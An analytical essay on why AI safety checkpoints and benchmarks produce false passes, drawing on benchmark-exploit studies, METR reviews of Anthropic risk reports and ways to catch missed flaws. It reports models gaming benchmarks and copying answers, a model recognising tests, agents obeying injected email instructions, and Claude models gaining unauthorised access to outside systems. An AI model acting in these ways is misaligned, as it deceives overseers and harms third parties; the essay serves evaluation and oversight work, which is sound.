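A test may have a low catch rate because it measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the property the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks, drawn from 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. A language model screened the articles that mentioned both benchmarks and language models, and 29 experts made the final selection. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what it was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them, and what its developers claimed.

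About 78 per cent of the articles defined the property they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

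The review leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, and reviewers who rated the same article agreed only moderately. It also counts weaknesses without measuring how much each one distorted the scores. A benchmark with a contested definition, for example, may still rank systems correctly.

About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format that is hard for some models to produce. In a security test, an email agent might obey an injected instruction but format the "send" command incorrectly. No email would be sent, and the test would count the agent as resistant. A more capable model that also obeyed the instruction would send the email.

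### Perfect scores for no work

A system can also get a high score without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes a program that researchers built to get the highest possible score on eight benchmarks for AI agents without solving any tasks. It scored 100 per cent or nearly 100 per cent on six of them, about 98 per cent on a seventh and 73 per cent on the last. Because of that 73 per cent, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning slightly overstated the result when it wrote that all eight allowed near-perfect scores.

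A month later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, extended the work to ten benchmarks. Their program could use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal test, but still got near-perfect scores on nine of them. They found 219 flaws, such as answers the agent could access and scoring programs that accepted results the agent could alter. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, automated repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent.

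These experiments show that such scores are possible, but not that published scores are false. Some models, however, have taken shortcuts without anyone building a program to take them. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed a score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history. Buntz reports that OpenAI retired a version of the same benchmark after an audit found flawed tests in 59.4 per cent of the problems it examined.

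The easiest way for an agent to pass a security test is to do nothing. The slides for *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* list this as a way to pass tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools during a conversation. An email agent with a broken mail connection will also appear to resist every attack, as will any agent if a bug stops the testers' attack program from working. Testers can detect a broken connection by counting the user tasks that the agent completes, and a broken attack program by running the same attacks against a copy of the agent without defences.

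### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

A model passes some checkpoints by scoring low on a test of a dangerous skill. Such a test stops being useful when most new models get nearly full marks, because it can no longer distinguish a competent model from a dangerous one. The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) describes this happening to cybersecurity benchmarks and quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which says that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, said that his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He sells an alternative to such benchmarks, but AISI also found that two new models broke into its hardest simulated network much sooner than expected.

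Developers whose tests have saturated must rely on weaker evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research automation had saturated, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

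Models may also recognise tests. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### Changes after the pass

Even a valid test covers only the system as it was when tested. A company might test its email agent in April, give it access to the calendar in June, and let it read a shared folder in August. Each change may look harmless, but together they could let the agent copy a salary list from the folder into a calendar that outsiders can see, which the April test could not have found.

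Small risks from such changes add up. Suppose the company changes the agent once a month, and each change has a 2 per cent chance of making a secure agent insecure. If the agent had a 15 per cent chance of being insecure when it passed, that chance rises to 30 per cent, the level for untested candidates, after about ten months. After a year it is 33 per cent, so a 12-month expiry date alone would come too late.

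A safeguard can also have a gap that nobody notices. The same blog commentary says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters around its models, and revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A checkpoint that relied on those filters during the gap would have been based on a false assumption, even if its tests of the model were good. The nightly questions used to detect a changed base model could include one request that the filter should block, to check that it still does.

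### Moving the threshold

A company under pressure to launch can turn a failure into a pass by changing the rules. The checkpoint for permission to send mail allowed at most one unwanted message in 473 scenarios. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a manager raises the limit to three messages, that chance rises to 30 per cent.

An insecure system can also pass because it is tested repeatedly. An agent with a 40 per cent chance of passing each test has a 78 per cent chance of passing at least once in three independent tries, even if nobody repairs it. A company should therefore require an explanation of each failure and a repair before retesting, and report every attempt.

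Frontier developers have changed their thresholds and commitments, as Anthropic did in February and August 2026, but it is harder to show that they did so because of commercial pressure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If an outside reviewer and a company can disagree about whether models have crossed it, the threshold leaves a lot of room for judgement.

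According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defends the changes to Anthropic's policy as necessary for flexibility. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei also says that the company can influence the industry much more if it stays at the frontier. He may be right, but anyone who accepts that argument has a reason to doubt every threshold that would cause a delay. Commercial pressure can work this way without anyone deciding to put profit before safety.

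### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of another part of the August report shows that outside reviewers can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that the models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic supported this claim with eight narrower ones, including that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely.

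The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A pass that depends on limited capability may not hold for the next model, which could be more capable.

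Examples in the internal report that were missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

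METR had reached a similar verdict on the February report's section about automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. In both cases, a reader who knew only that an outside assessor had agreed would have overestimated the quality of the company's case.

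### Ways to reduce false passes

**Unpublished tests** make it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks back, and note that models did much worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school mathematics. The company could compare its agent's results on published and unpublished attacks. If the agent resists 98 per cent of the published attacks but only 80 per cent of similar unpublished ones, its developers have probably trained it on the published list. However, secrecy also makes mistakes in the tests harder to find. The Berkeley researchers found 219 flaws because they could inspect the benchmarks, so at least one independent assessor should see the unpublished tests. If the company rents its model, running the tests also reveals the attacks to the vendor.

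A company can use **planted flaws** to estimate how many weaknesses its assessors catch. Before the test, it can give them copies of the agent with known weaknesses, such as a missing check on outside addresses. If they find 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 39 to 78. In the example with 1,000 companies, a catch rate in that range would mean that between 9 and 22 per cent of the passes were insecure. The interval applies only to weaknesses like the planted ones.

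Known incidents can also be used to estimate how many incidents a search catches. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found all four again and no others as serious. Finding four out of four is compatible with a catch rate as low as 47 per cent, and the searchers already knew what these four looked like.

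**Expiry dates** limit how long an outdated result stays in force, but they do nothing for a test that was poor to begin with.

Assessors with full access can examine evidence that a company would not publish, but outsiders may then have to take the assessors' word for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list important evidence that it could not discuss.

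Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the assessors. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly assessor and nobody would know. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, also thinks it is too early to talk about verification for the risk of losing control of AI, because she considers companies' claims about that risk still too imprecise to confirm or refute. Her objection applies less to a claim such as "no listed file leaves without a signature", which an assessor can test directly.

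### Are checkpoints worth having?

Checkpoints are still useful because a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. In the example, 180 insecure agents and 35 secure ones fail, so a failure raises the chance that an agent is insecure from 30 to 84 per cent, while a pass lowers it only to 15 per cent. A failure is informative because the test rarely fails a secure agent. If the test failed 40 per cent of secure agents, a failure would raise the chance only to 39 per cent, and managers would have some reason to ignore it.

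The checkpoint also reduces the number of insecure agents that go into service from 300 to 120, but it delays 35 secure ones. The security benefit can disappear if managers treat a pass as proof that an agent is secure. Suppose staff stop watching agents that have passed, and an unwatched insecure agent does three times as much damage as a watched one. The 120 insecure agents then do as much damage as 360 watched ones, so the companies would have been better off with no checkpoint and 300 insecure agents under careful watch.

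A fixed decision date has some value even when the test is weak, because people have to gather and examine their evidence. While preparing material for METR, and before METR had assessed any of it, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed. Before the company with the email agent allowed it to send mail, someone would similarly have to list the files that must never leave the company, check the agent's current permissions, and sign the decision.
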